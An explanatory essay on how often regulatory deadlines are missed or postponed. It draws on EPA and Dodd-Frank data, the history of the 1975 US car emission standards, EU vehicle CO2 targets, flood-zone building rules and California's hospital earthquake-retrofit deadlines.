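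The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes much federal regulation, reported a share of missed deadlines close to GAO's. Its paper *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* reviewed more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and reported that the agency had missed 84 percent of them, by an average of 4.3 years. That average is about twice GAO's, perhaps because the group looked at the periodic reviews of existing standards. The average delay it reported was 7.8 years for industry-wide rules but only 1.9 years for decisions on state plans. The group blames the EPA for preferring its own projects, but this explanation leaves out the lawsuits and the workload.

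Groups on the left have also complained about late rules. Atherley cites a Public Citizen report, which found that agencies had missed the deadline for 78 percent of 159 rules in 2011. That was also one of the worst years in Atherley's own data, so the figure should not be taken as typical.

### How a late rule can count as "met"

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required financial regulators to write about 400 rules, around 280 of them by a specified date. The law firm Davis Polk tracked their progress in reports including its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), its three-year (2013), four-year (2014) and six-year (2016) reports, and a quarterly report (2015). The trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance also reported the firm's figures for May 2012.

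| Date | Deadlines passed | Rule finished ("met") | Rule unfinished ("missed") | Share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2012 | 221 | 73 | 148 | 67% |
| 18 July 2012 | 221 | 85 | 136 | 62% |
| 15 July 2013 | 279 | 107 | 172 | 62% |
| 18 July 2014 | 280 | 153 | 127 | 45% |
| End of March 2015 | 271 | 180 | 91 | 34% |
| 19 July 2016 | 271 | 210 | 61 | 23% |

It looks as if regulators became much more punctual after 2013. In fact almost all of the deadlines had already passed by then, and only one more passed in the following year. What changed was that regulators finished at least 45 overdue rules, which then counted as "met". (Davis Polk later shortened its list of required rules slightly, which is why the number of deadlines falls to 271.)

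The table still shows that at least 184 of 279 rules, or 66 percent, were late. In July 2013, 172 rules were overdue and unfinished. At least 12 others had already been finished late, because the number of unfinished rules fell from 148 to 136 between May and July 2012 while the number of deadlines that had passed stayed at 221. The true share is higher if regulators were late with any of the other 95.

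Someone who read only the 2016 report could therefore conclude that regulators had missed 23 percent of their deadlines, when they had missed at least 66 percent. The lower figure correctly measures how much work remained, but not whether work was done on time. GAO's 2000 figure compares each completed action with its due date, so it includes actions completed late but leaves out those the EPA had not completed.

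### Do deadlines make agencies faster?

Agencies miss many deadlines, and the raw totals give mixed evidence on whether deadlines make a difference. By July 2016, regulators had finished 77 percent of the Dodd-Frank rules whose deadlines had passed, but only about 54 percent of the rest, nearly all of which had no deadline. By 2005, under the Clean Air Act amendments, the EPA had completed 87 percent of the actions whose deadlines had passed and 97 percent of those without deadlines.

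Neither comparison is fair, because Congress doesn't set deadlines at random. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set them for more important rules, which presumably take more work. The two concluded that deadlines do speed agencies up, but only modestly. *A Race for the Regs* (2018) found that agencies also finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that deadlines speed them up further.

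A deadline also makes it more likely that an agency will write the rule at all. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) matched more than 40 years of statutes with the rules that several agencies issued under them. Only about 40 percent of the authorisations led to a binding rule. The chance was higher if Congress had made the rule mandatory or set a deadline, but in a sizeable minority of cases agencies failed to write rules that Congress had clearly ordered.

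Statutory deadlines can make the timing of rules harder to predict. In *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, Lavertu and Yackee (2014) compared agencies' published target dates with their actual finish dates for federal rules proposed over ten years. Agencies were more likely to finish rules that had statutory deadlines, but they also overran their targets for those rules by more. A firm that plans around an agency's target date is therefore more likely to be misled when the rule has a statutory deadline.

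Although GAO had documented the EPA's missed deadlines under the 1990 amendments, it thought the deadlines had played an important role because they gave the agency's work a structure. This is the auditors' judgement, but it fits the other studies. An agency can miss a deadline and still finish earlier than it would have without one.

### Do they make decisions worse?

An agency can meet a tight deadline by issuing an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies were more likely to use these rules when they faced a deadline. Some courts accept a deadline as an excuse for skipping the usual steps, so an agency that wants to avoid public comment may even welcome a deadline.

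Tight deadlines can also reduce the quality of regulatory analysis. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis* compared scores for the economic analysis behind major rules. Interim final rules on homeland security under George W. Bush, and on the Affordable Care Act under Barack Obama, had less thorough analysis than other major rules. The study attributes this to the combination of a very tight deadline and a president's signature policy, not to either alone.

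Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, used a mathematical model to show why speed and accuracy conflict. In the model, a regulator reviews a case, such as a new drug, and learns more about it each month. Suppose that s is the regulator's uncertainty at the start and σ² measures how noisy the evidence is. The uncertainty that remains after t months is

*V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²).*

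If s is 1 and σ² is 6, for example, the uncertainty falls to 0.50 after six months and 0.33 after twelve. The regulator approves the drug once the expected benefit outweighs the value of waiting for more evidence. A reward for deciding by month six leads the regulator to approve some drugs while the uncertainty is still high, and some of these will turn out to be unsafe. The error rate can rise exponentially as the reward grows. In the model, deadlines shorten the average review, but under many conditions they also make review times more variable.

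In 1992 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and tied them to industry fees that paid for some of its staff. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008, and found that after the change, approvals bunched just before the deadline. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline. The chance that one still under review would be approved was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold from the sixth month to the eighth. There had been no such peak before 1992.

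Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Compared with drugs approved at other times, their odds of receiving a new severe warning label were 3.3 times as high, and their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the experience of the company. But they could not assign drugs to deadlines at random, so some drugs may have both taken longer to review and been riskier in ways the adjustments missed.

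It is uncertain how far this applies to rules. The FDA stood to lose money and staff if it was late, but agencies usually don't face that risk when they write rules. A hurried rule is also easier to correct than an unsafe drug that patients have already taken. Still, interim final rules have weaker economic analysis, which suggests that haste makes rulemaking somewhat worse too.

### When does a late rule delay the firms?

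A late rule often gives firms more time, because they can't comply with requirements that don't yet exist. The amount of extra time depends on how the law sets the compliance deadline.

The invented law on smoke filters required the regulator to write the detailed rule by March 2031 and factories to comply by July 2032, 16 months later. Suppose the regulator finishes in March 2033, two years late, which is about the average delay GAO found for late EPA rules on general air quality. If the law gives factories 16 months from the date of the rule, their deadline automatically moves to July 2034. If the law fixes the deadline at July 2032, it passes eight months before anyone knows what the rule requires. The legislature then has to move the deadline, or the regulator has to hold off enforcement.

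A shorter delay causes a different problem under a fixed date. If the regulator finishes in January 2032, ten months late, factories have six months to buy and install equipment instead of the planned 16. They did not cause the delay, and they now have a reasonable case for a postponement.

Waiting for a rule can hurt firms. Wu (2025) notes that they have to plan for possible agency decisions. A firm that buys the wrong filter before the rule is issued may have to pay for a second one. But when the overdue rule would tighten an existing standard, firms can usually carry on under the old one. The EPA, for example, did not dispute that it had failed to update its emission standards for plants that burn hazardous waste, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered it to finish by the end of 2025. Until the agency did so, the plants did not have to meet any new limits.

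Still, the rate at which agencies miss rulemaking deadlines is not a direct measure of how often firms get more time to comply. A late rule may leave the compliance deadline unchanged if the schedule had enough slack. States may also act first, as many did on solvents and spray paints. A regulator can also finish a rule on time and postpone compliance afterward, in which case the rulemaking deadline still counts as met.

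### How often do firms get more time?

Nobody seems to have counted compliance deadlines in the United States or the European Union as broadly as Atherley counted rulemaking deadlines. Doing so would mean listing all the rules adopted in some period, recording each one's original compliance date, and checking what happened. It would also require a definition of postponement, because a regulator can change the compliance deadline, keep it but delay enforcement, or grant extensions to individual firms. Only the first necessarily changes the text of the rule.

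New presidential administrations often delay rules that their predecessors finished but that have not yet taken effect. In a 2017 memo, the consultancy The Regulatory Group described ten cases in which an agency delayed the date a published rule would take effect and then withdrew the rule. In three of them, the agency did no further rulemaking. The memo covers only withdrawn rules, so it cannot show how often a delayed rule eventually takes effect.

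A postponement can also help firms even if it turns out to be illegal. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that an extended compliance deadline may already have benefited the industry by the time a court rules against the agency. Counting such a postponement as cancelled would leave out the time firms gained.

The remaining evidence is a collection of well-known cases, some of them extreme. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for the driving licences that Americans use to board domestic flights. Sylvester notes that its stated purpose was to implement the standards rapidly. The first compliance deadline was in 2008, but enforcement at airports did not begin until 2025.

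Cases like this make postponements seem more common than they are, because people write about deadlines that move much more often than about deadlines that hold. Suppose regulators set 1,000 compliance deadlines and postpone 100. Journalists and academics write about 50 of those 100, but only 18 of the 900 that hold. Someone who reads all their work will learn of 68 deadlines, of which 50, or 74 percent, moved, even though regulators postponed only 10 percent of all deadlines.

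Repeated postponements can also make the share of dates missed much higher than the share of rules delayed. Imagine 100 rules, of which 90 keep their original date and ten move three times each. Only 10 percent of the rules are delayed, but those ten rules have 40 dates between them and miss 30, so 30 of all 130 dates are missed, or 23 percent. A firm that wants to know whether its rule will apply on the first date needs the 10 percent figure. If the rule has already moved once, neither figure is much use, since every rule in this example that moves once moves again.

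The best-known postponements in car emissions, medical devices, finance and AI come from collections of this kind. These cases can show why a deadline moved and for how long, but not how likely the next deadline is to move.

An average over all rules would probably understate how often deadlines slip for expensive rules. Most rules are routine, and firms have little reason to fight a deadline that costs them almost nothing to meet. A rule that costs an industry billions is more likely to attract lobbying and lawsuits. A more useful sample would cover only expensive rules, including those that took effect on time. It could use, for example, the rules that American agencies class as "economically significant" because their effects exceed $100 million a year.

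## What happened to the 1975 car emission standards?

In December 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in car exhaust by at least 90 percent, starting with 1975 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent starting with 1976 models. The hydrocarbon limit did not take effect until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and Congress weakened the nitrogen oxide limit. But by then almost all carmakers had been using catalytic converters for years, which burn off pollutants as they pass through the exhaust system.

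The 1970 limits were technology-forcing, meaning that Congress set them beyond what existing technology could do so that carmakers would develop something better. The research organisation Equitable Growth (2016) calls the 1970 Clean Air Act probably the most famous American technology-forcing law. Congress had some reason to think carmakers needed forcing. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Two years before the suit, the health secretary had told senators that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand".

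Congress also knew that the carmakers might fail to meet the 1975 limits. It let the EPA suspend the limits for one year on four conditions. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest. The company had to have made all good-faith efforts to comply. It also had to show that effective technology was not available, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated that it was.

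### How the dates moved

The EPA and Congress between them postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits four times.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Postponed to | Original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1976 (by the EPA in 1973), 1977 (Congress, 1974), 1978 (EPA, 1975), 1980 (Congress, 1977) | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | The same, except that in 1977 Congress chose 1981 | 1981, but 1983 for cars with waivers |
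| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1977 (EPA, 1973), 1978 (Congress, 1974), then 1981 with a weaker limit of 1.0 (Congress, 1977) | 1994 |

The EPA gave carbon monoxide waivers to about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars, which could then emit up to 7.0 grams per mile, twice the limit (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004, *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*). Small American manufacturers could also get waivers from the nitrogen oxide limit.

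### Predicting what a car would emit

Volvo asked for a suspension in March 1972, and Ford, General Motors (GM), Chrysler and International Harvester soon followed. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had 60 days to decide, and in May he refused them all. The four American companies appealed. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), describes how little evidence Ruckelshaus had. Only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits, and none had completed the 50,000 miles over which the law required the controls to keep working.

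Ruckelshaus therefore relied on a prediction:

*emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor*

Pollution controls wear out, so one would expect a factor above 1, and the National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. But the EPA's factors for Ford and Chrysler were below 1, which implied their cars would get cleaner with age. The best Chrysler emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. Multiplying that by the EPA's factor of 0.67 gives 0.18, well under the limit of 0.41. Multiplying it by the academy's 2.5 gives 0.68, and the car fails.

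GM had done little testing of the most promising type of catalyst. The EPA took the emissions of a GM car with no catalyst and estimated how much a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would have reduced them.

In February 1973 the court sent the decision back without ordering a suspension. It ruled that once the companies had produced test results showing they could not comply, the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but said he did not know enough to judge the statistics. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its method before deciding.

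### Which mistake would be worse?

The court also compared two possible mistakes. The EPA might refuse a suspension and later find that carmakers could not comply, or grant one and later find that they could have.

Suppose wrongly refusing to suspend the standards does nine times as much harm as wrongly suspending them. The EPA should then refuse only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the technology will work. At exactly 90 percent, a one-in-ten chance of the larger harm balances a nine-in-ten chance of the smaller one. The court gave no such figures, but it concluded that a wrong refusal was the greater risk.

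It thought wrongly suspending the standards would do modest harm, because 1974 models were already much cleaner than uncontrolled cars. Strict limits might even increase pollution for a while if buyers disliked the new models and kept their old cars longer.

The harm from a wrong refusal depended on what the EPA would do next. It had the power to stop Ford, GM and Chrysler from selling any 1975 car that failed, but about one American job in seven depended on car production, and the court wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Muskie, the Act's main author, had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown was near. Carmakers therefore had little reason to believe that the EPA would block their sales.

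George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, thought that wrongly refusing a suspension was still safer than wrongly granting one. If the EPA refused and nobody could comply, it could relax the limits later. If it suspended them needlessly, companies would rely on the suspension, and it would probably be too late to reinstate the limits.

### The laggard problem

The court answered Allen that relaxing a limit late harms the companies that prepared for it. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM at the time. It had worked closely with Engelhard, a catalyst maker, on catalysts that used precious metals, while GM had mostly tested other metals. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare a model for production, so Ford would have to commit itself long before anyone knew whether GM could comply.

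If GM then failed, the EPA would probably relax the limits to a level that GM could meet. Ford would lose out to GM because it had tooled up for limits that no longer applied, and its cleaner cars would probably perform worse than GM's.

The court saw no workable remedy, though it discussed two possibilities in a footnote. The EPA could require some of the laggard's cars to meet a limit that only the leader's technology could reach, or Congress could compensate the leader. The court thought that Congress had not intended the first, which would also be very hard to administer, and that the EPA could not rely on Congress to do the second. If the EPA suspends a standard early, the leader has at least not yet paid for its new production lines, although Ford had already paid for its research.

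International Harvester raised a similar difficulty when it asked for a suspension covering only its own vehicles. The EPA's lawyers objected that the company could then undercut rivals that had paid for catalysts. The court instead ruled that the 1975 limits did not cover any company's light trucks, so that no single company would benefit.

The court called the suspension a "safety valve" and argued that regulators can enforce a strict rule more firmly when it has a safety valve. It also warned that it was not supporting any suspension beyond 1976. The EPA and Congress then postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide deadlines three more times.

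### A suspension with conditions

Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 limits in April 1973. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), the record of a hearing on the suspension, reprints his reasons. Testing had advanced quickly. Six of GM's latest cars had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits. EPA staff now estimated, with 95 percent confidence, how much of each company's sales could comply:

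| Company | Share of sales able to meet the 1975 limits |
|---|---|
| GM | At least 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | None |
| Whole industry | At least 66% |

GM was now well ahead of Ford, only two months after the court had worried that Ford would lose its lead. The EPA had changed its method, so it is unclear how much the companies' positions had actually changed. Either way, a regulator that tried to compensate the leader or penalise the laggard could easily have picked the wrong company.

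Ruckelshaus did not think 66 percent would satisfy the demand for new cars, but he was more concerned about production. Carmakers would need more than ten million catalysts in the first year and had no significant experience mass-producing cars with them. A shortage or a faulty part could stop assembly lines. He said he might have discounted this warning if only carmakers had given it. But Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst containers, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, even though it would lose sales from a delay.

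He therefore set two levels of interim limits. Cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, had to meet limits strict enough to require catalysts. Cars sold in the other states could emit only about half as much hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide as 1974 models, a limit he expected most of them to meet without catalysts.

Ruckelshaus had considered a single national limit between the California limit and the one for the other states. The companies with the best engines might have met it with few catalysts or none, while others would have had to fit catalysts to nearly all their cars. The California limits made every company gain experience with catalysts on a small part of its production. Chen and colleagues found that most manufacturers also used catalysts to meet the 1975 limits in the other states.

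### Did Chrysler hold back on purpose?

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, used game theory to analyse how carmakers might respond to such rules. A carmaker might deliberately invest too little in research. Regulators learn what is feasible largely from what companies achieve, so less research makes a strict limit look less achievable.

A made-up example shows how a company can save money by doing less research. Suppose heavy research costs $100 million and leads to an 80 percent chance that the regulator will keep the limit, which would cost another $500 million to meet. Light research costs $20 million and lowers that chance to 30 percent. The expected cost is $500 million with heavy research and $170 million with light research. Heavy research becomes cheaper only if a company that did light research would lose more than a further $1.1 billion when the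 regulator kept the limit. A shutdown could cause a loss that large, but the threat of one works only if the company believes it.

Chrysler's record fits this account. In each of the three years after the 1970 Act, it spent between a tenth and a sixth as much on emission control as Ford or GM, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it chose Universal Oil Products over Engelhard as a catalyst supplier, which saved about $5 a car. Chrysler had run nine cars with Engelhard's version of the chosen design but had never tested Universal Oil Products' version in a car.

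The law allowed Ruckelshaus to refuse Chrysler a suspension if the company had not acted in good faith. He found, "with serious reservations", that it had, and said the deciding factor was that the opposite finding could force it to close. Like the threat to shut down the industry, the good-faith condition was therefore weak because its penalty was too severe to use.

Chrysler's behaviour has simpler explanations than strategic under-investment. It may have just wanted to save money, and it was much smaller than its two main rivals. American Motors spent about as much as Chrysler relative to its market share, and Ruckelshaus had no serious doubts about its good faith. Strategic under-investment also doesn't explain why Ford and GM spent so heavily. They may have done so because neither could be sure the other would fail. The EPA could refuse a suspension if enough of the industry could comply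 to meet basic demand, and a company that was not ready might then have few cars to sell.

The EPA also had sources of information other than the carmakers. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case had created an "information vacuum" by forbidding carmakers to share research on emission controls. The EPA held hearings and subpoenaed catalyst makers, which had an interest in showing that their products worked but also needed carmakers as customers. One of them, Engelhard, testified that Chrysler had turned it down partly because of its aggressive testimony at the 1972 hearings. Ruckelshaus thought Engelhard's account of the crucial meeting more probable than Chrysler's, but he could not determine whether the testimony had affected Chrysler's decision.

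### Did the deadline fail?

None of the deadlines in the 1970 Act held. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide limit at least six years late, and the original nitrogen oxide limit 18 years late. Muskie told the 1973 hearing that before Congress acted, the industry had agreed at the White House to achieve "clean car goals" by 1980. If those goals were similar to the final limits, Congress ended up close to the date the industry had already accepted.

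But a large part of the planned reduction still came on time, in the 1975 models. By the EPA's figures, 1974 models could emit about a third as much hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide as uncontrolled cars. The 1975 interim limits lowered that to about a sixth of the uncontrolled level, and the original limits would have lowered it to about a twentieth.

The catalytic converter also arrived on time, and there is good evidence that regulation was responsible. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, studied patents for emission controls between 1970 and 1998 and concluded that the technology-forcing standards had led to more innovation, and that American companies became more innovative relative to foreign ones. Patents do not show how much cleaner cars became, however. Resilience's *How California's war on smog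 and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) notes that today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970 and credits the converter and California's early standards, though decades of later rules also contributed.

A mandate alone does not guarantee such a result. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the converter with the airbag, which the Department of Transportation mandated in 1969. Airbags took nearly 20 years to come into general use. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and the regulatory process, not to the cost or complexity of the technology. Both technologies started with a strict mandate, so the comparison is better evidence about how regulators should manage a deadline than about whether to set one. Two cases are too few to show which part of the process mattered most.

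The short deadline had the drawback of favouring devices that companies could add to existing engines. Honda had developed an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalyst, and the National Academy of Sciences considered it superior technology, but other carmakers would have needed more than five years to convert their factories to produce it. Ruckelshaus thought that many 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if companies had started work on such engines in early 1971, though he admitted that this was hindsight.

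Carmakers had also exaggerated the cost of complying. Chen and colleagues found that regulators usually underestimated costs, while the industry usually overestimated them by a wider margin. They cite estimates of $875 to $1,350 per car (in 2002 dollars) for the controls on 1981 models. The higher figure is substantial, but emission rules had only a minor effect on total car sales.

The evidence better supports the view that the deadline forced carmakers to adopt the converter early, though it is harder to say how early. If they would otherwise have waited until 1980, the date they had accepted at the White House, the gain was about five years. It would be larger if they had broken that promise, and smaller if they had started using converters before 1980. The interim limits were a large part of the reason for the early adoption. If the EPA had suspended the 1975 limits and left the 1974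 ones in place, carmakers would have had little reason to use catalysts in 1975.

### Do recent vehicle rules follow the same pattern?

European carbon dioxide rules for cars have followed part of the same pattern. EU law requires new cars in 2035 to emit 100 percent less than in 2021. The European Commission proposed lowering the target to 90 percent in December 2025, and three political groups in the European Parliament agreed on 87.5 percent in October 2026, according to Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*.

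The Parliament's environment committee backed that figure in November by 48 votes to 30, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Manufacturers could also use credits for low-carbon European steel to offset up to 7.5 percent of 2021 emissions. The committee wants to lower the 2030 target for vans from 50 to 35 percent and the 2035 target from 100 to 80 percent. Its text is a negotiating position and has not changed the law.

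The proposal resembles the treatment of nitrogen oxides in 1977, because it would weaken the target itself. But it comes nine years before the deadline, before carmakers have tooled up for their 2035 models, so it should do less harm to the leaders than the last-minute relaxation the D.C. Circuit feared. Companies that have already built electric-car factories would still lose some of their advantage.

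The EU's 2025 target is closer to the American case. It required carmakers to cut average emissions to 15 percent below the 2021 level. In 2025, with the target already in force, the EU decided to let them meet it on average over 2025 to 2027. This gave companies that were behind two more years to catch up and reduced the benefit to others of having prepared on time.

The United States has recently cancelled vehicle emission rules, not just postponed them. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling the federal waivers for California's electric-car and truck rules. Ruckelshaus had used the same waiver power in 1973 to introduce catalysts in California first. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles. Carmakers that had invested to meet those limits are in much the same position the court feared for Ford, except that they have no later federal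 deadline to make the investment worthwhile.

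## When must an old building meet a new code?

Buildings last much longer than cars, and some stand for a century. A building usually has to meet only the code in force when it was built, and an owner who only maintains it may never have to meet a later one.

The exemption can end when the owner changes the building's use. Someone who turns a warehouse into flats, for example, must usually add the exits and alarms required for sleeping areas. A large enough alteration or repair can also end it. Many American codes once had a "25–50 percent rule". The whole building had to meet the current code if the work cost more than half the building's value, but only the altered parts did if it cost between a quarter and a half. Critics said the rule discouraged owners from renovating old buildings, and in 1998 New Jersey adopted a code that sets requirements by the type of work instead of its cost.

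### The 50 percent rule for flood zones

The US National Flood Insurance Program still uses a cost threshold. Towns must adopt the threshold for their residents to be able to buy federal flood insurance. In a mapped flood zone, a new house must have its lowest floor at or above the expected height of a severe flood. A house that predates the town's flood map is exempt until its owner makes a "substantial improvement", which means work costing at least 50 percent of the building's market value, excluding land. Damage that would cost that much to repair also ends the exemption, even if the owner repairs only part of it.

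Suppose a house is worth $200,000 without its land, and raising it would cost $80,000:

| Work | Share of value | Must the owner raise the house? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $95,000 extension | 47.5% | No | $95,000 |
| A $105,000 extension | 52.5% | Yes | $185,000 |
| $55,000 of work now and $50,000 in three years, counted separately | 27.5%, then 25% | No | $105,000 |
| The same, in a town that adds up ten years of work | 52.5% | Yes, at the second stage | $185,000 |
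| A flood does $105,000 of damage and the owner repairs $40,000 of it | 52.5% | Yes | $120,000 |

The second extension involves only $10,000 more work than the first but costs the owner $90,000 more, so few people would knowingly build it. They can build something smaller or divide the work into phases. Federal guidance treats the phases of a single project as one improvement, but an owner who waits a few years can often present the second phase as a new project, so some towns add up all the work done over five or ten years. An owner can also understate the cost of the work or find an appraiser who values the house more highly. If the house above were appraised at $220,000, the $105,000 extension would be below the threshold.

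A house's exemption normally passes to whoever buys it, but California is considering whether it always should. Fire victims in Los Angeles received relief from some building rules to help them rebuild. Lathan (2026), in *Sacramento Report*, describes concern that developers could exploit the relief and a proposal to hold new owners of destroyed homes to stricter rules.

### California's hospital deadlines

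All these triggers depend on the owner doing something. A retrofit law, such as California's for hospitals, instead ends the exemption on a set date. After a 1971 earthquake near Los Angeles, the state required new hospitals to be able to keep operating after an earthquake, but exempted existing ones. Legislators extended the requirement to existing hospitals after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, which killed at least 57 people (KFF Health News, *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*).

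The 1994 law had two main deadlines. By 2008, owners had to strengthen any building at significant risk of collapse or stop using it for acute care. By 2030, every acute-care building must be able to keep working after a strong earthquake. *Structural and Non-Structural Performance Categories*, published by the state's Department of Health Care Access and Information, says the 2030 standard covers equipment as well as the structure. Pipes, ceilings and lifts must stay in place, and the hospital needs enough water and fuel for 72 hours. Jonathan Stewart, an engineering professor, told KFF Health News that some Turkish hospitals were intact but unusable after the 2023 earthquake there.

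HCAI's *Changes to Seismic Safety Law* lists 17 laws that altered the programme between 2000 and 2024. Not all of them moved a deadline, but several did:

| Year | Change | Who could use it | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Original deadline for buildings at risk of collapse | – | 2008 |
| By 2006 | Early extensions | Hospitals whose closure would leave the area short of care | 2013 |
| 2006 | Up to two more years | Hospitals that already had an extension and met certain conditions | 2015 |
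| 2007 | Seven years beyond 2013 | City and county hospitals, and others in financial hardship, if they replaced the building | 2020 |
| 2011 | Up to seven years beyond 2013 | Judged on the building's strength, the community's need and the hospital's finances | 2020 |
| 2018 | Further extension | Hospitals retrofitting or replacing a building | July 2022 |
| 2018 | Further extension | Hospitals rebuilding | 2025 |
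| 2024 | First general delay to the 2030 deadline | Small, rural, district and some other hospitals | 2033, or 2035 at the latest |

Some hospitals therefore had 17 more years than the original law allowed to deal with buildings that might collapse. A hospital could also gain time without an extension if the state calculated that a building's probability of collapse was no more than 1.2 percent. The building then moved to the category with the 2030 deadline, even if nobody had strengthened it.

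The California Hospital Association's *2030 Seismic Requirements* says that all hospitals will have met the earlier standard by mid-2026. If that is right, the law will have removed the most dangerous buildings 18 years late.

### Will hospitals meet the 2030 deadline?

The 2030 deadline has held better so far. A 2023–24 bill listed by the California State Senate would have moved it to 2040, but it did not become law. Another bill would have let any hospital apply for up to five more years. It passed without a "no" vote, according to the California Hospital Association (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower law instead, and HCAI's August 2026 timeline still shows 1 January 2030 as the general deadline.

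In August 2026, HCAI (2026) counted 3,357 acute-care hospital buildings, of which 2,689 met the structural standard for 2030 and 644 did not. The remaining 24 were in neither group, perhaps because they still had the lowest rating or no rating. More buildings fell short on equipment, with hospitals reporting 1,855, more than half of the total, below the 2030 equipment standard.

In 2024, KFF Health News reported that 674 buildings fell short structurally. About two years later, the number had dropped by only 30, to 644. It would have to fall by about 16 a month to reach zero by 2030. Comparing the two rates is a little unfair, since a retrofit takes years and many projects will finish close to the deadline. Owners say they will strengthen 383 of the remaining buildings and stop providing acute care in 191. They have no valid plan for 17, and their plans for the other 53 are unknown.

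Hospitals had to file these plans by January 2026. By late March, 343 hospitals had filed, 16 of them late, and 47 had not (HCAI, 2026). Only 42 hospitals had applied for a delay. By August the state had approved five applications, denied seven and sent the others back with comments. Even if it approved all of those, roughly nine in ten hospitals would still face the 2030 deadline.

### Who should pay, and who should wait?

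A 2019 study by the research organisation RAND, which the hospital association paid for, estimated the total cost at between $34 billion and $143 billion, with an average of more than $92 million for each retrofitted building. Individual projects can cost much less. Riverside County has budgeted $52.9 million for seismic work at its medical centre, according to *Supervisors OK Final Budget for Seismic Safety Project at County Hospital* (2026). Alameda Hospital, near Oakland, expected to spend about $25 million.

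The hospital association argues that many hospitals will miss the deadline and have to close, leaving patients without care. That would be a serious loss, particularly in a rural area with only one hospital. But the law removes individual buildings from acute care, so owners' plans to withdraw 191 buildings do not mean that 191 hospitals will close. An owner may be able to move patients to another building or use the old one for something else.

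Unions representing nurses and other medical workers say that hospitals have had enough time and that most have enough money. "They've had 30 years to do this," said Cathy Kennedy, a president of the California Nurses Association. California's hospitals made $3.2 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2024, but margins were uneven, at 13 percent for the most profitable fourth of hospitals and minus 5 percent for the least profitable fourth.

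Those figures support Newsom's argument that extensions should go only to hospitals with a demonstrated need and "a clear path to compliance". A general extension would also have been open to hospitals that could afford the work. But with selective extensions, the state has to judge which hospitals are in need, and this isn't always obvious.

One of the 42 applicants, for example, is the hospital on the Mendocino coast. Coryell (2026) reported in *Mendocino Coast hospital board to vote Thursday on borrowing* that the hospital's owner, the Mendocino Coast Health Care District, had $18.7 million in the bank but wanted to borrow up to $20 million for the work. The district says it can fund the project without raising property tax assessments, yet it has scheduled structural work until fiscal year 2031. It arguably has the money already, but it also needs cash to run a hospital, and a local tax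 that helps pay its bills ends in 2030.

State grants will not close the gap. By August 2026 the state had awarded $18.2 million to small and rural hospitals and had about $50 million left, enough for two projects the size of Alameda's.

Refusing an extension can make a hospital find money elsewhere. In 2022 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have given Alameda Hospital more time. The hospital's operator and the local health district then used a property tax to help back a loan, and they expected to finish construction in 2027. Alameda still applied for a delay under the 2024 law.

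### A retrofit law that mostly worked

Sixteen people died in the Northridge earthquake when the upper floors of one apartment building collapsed onto its ground floor. Los Angeles has thousands of similar wood-frame buildings, many with open parking where the ground-floor walls should be. In 2015 the city ordered owners to strengthen those built under pre-1978 codes, except for residential buildings with three or fewer units.

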